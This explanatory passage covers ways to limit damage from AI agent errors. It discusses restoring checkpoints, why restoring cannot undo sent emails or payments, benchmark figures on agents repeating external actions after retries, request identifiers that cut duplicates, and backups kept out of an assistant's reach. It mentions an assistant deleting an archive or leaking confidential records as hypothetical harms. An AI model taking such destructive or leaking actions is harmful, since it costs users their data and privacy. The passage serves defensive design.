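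A checkpoint saves the state of a run so that engineers can return to it, but this only helps if they notice the problem in time and choose a checkpoint from before it began. Even then, the restored agent may repeat the error, as it would have in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo a sent email or a payment. If the restored state has no record that an invoice was paid, the agent may pay it again. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message repeated the external action in 53 percent of trials. In another, attaching a unique identifier to each request, so that the receiving system could recognize duplicates, lowered the rate of repeated actions from 28 to 4 percent.

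Keeping a backup of the archive where the assistant can't reach it reduces the danger in another way. The assistant may be just as likely to delete the archive, but if the backup is complete and recent, the clerk can restore the files, so the deletion no longer counts as a disaster. A backup doesn't help if the assistant sends confidential records to a stranger.
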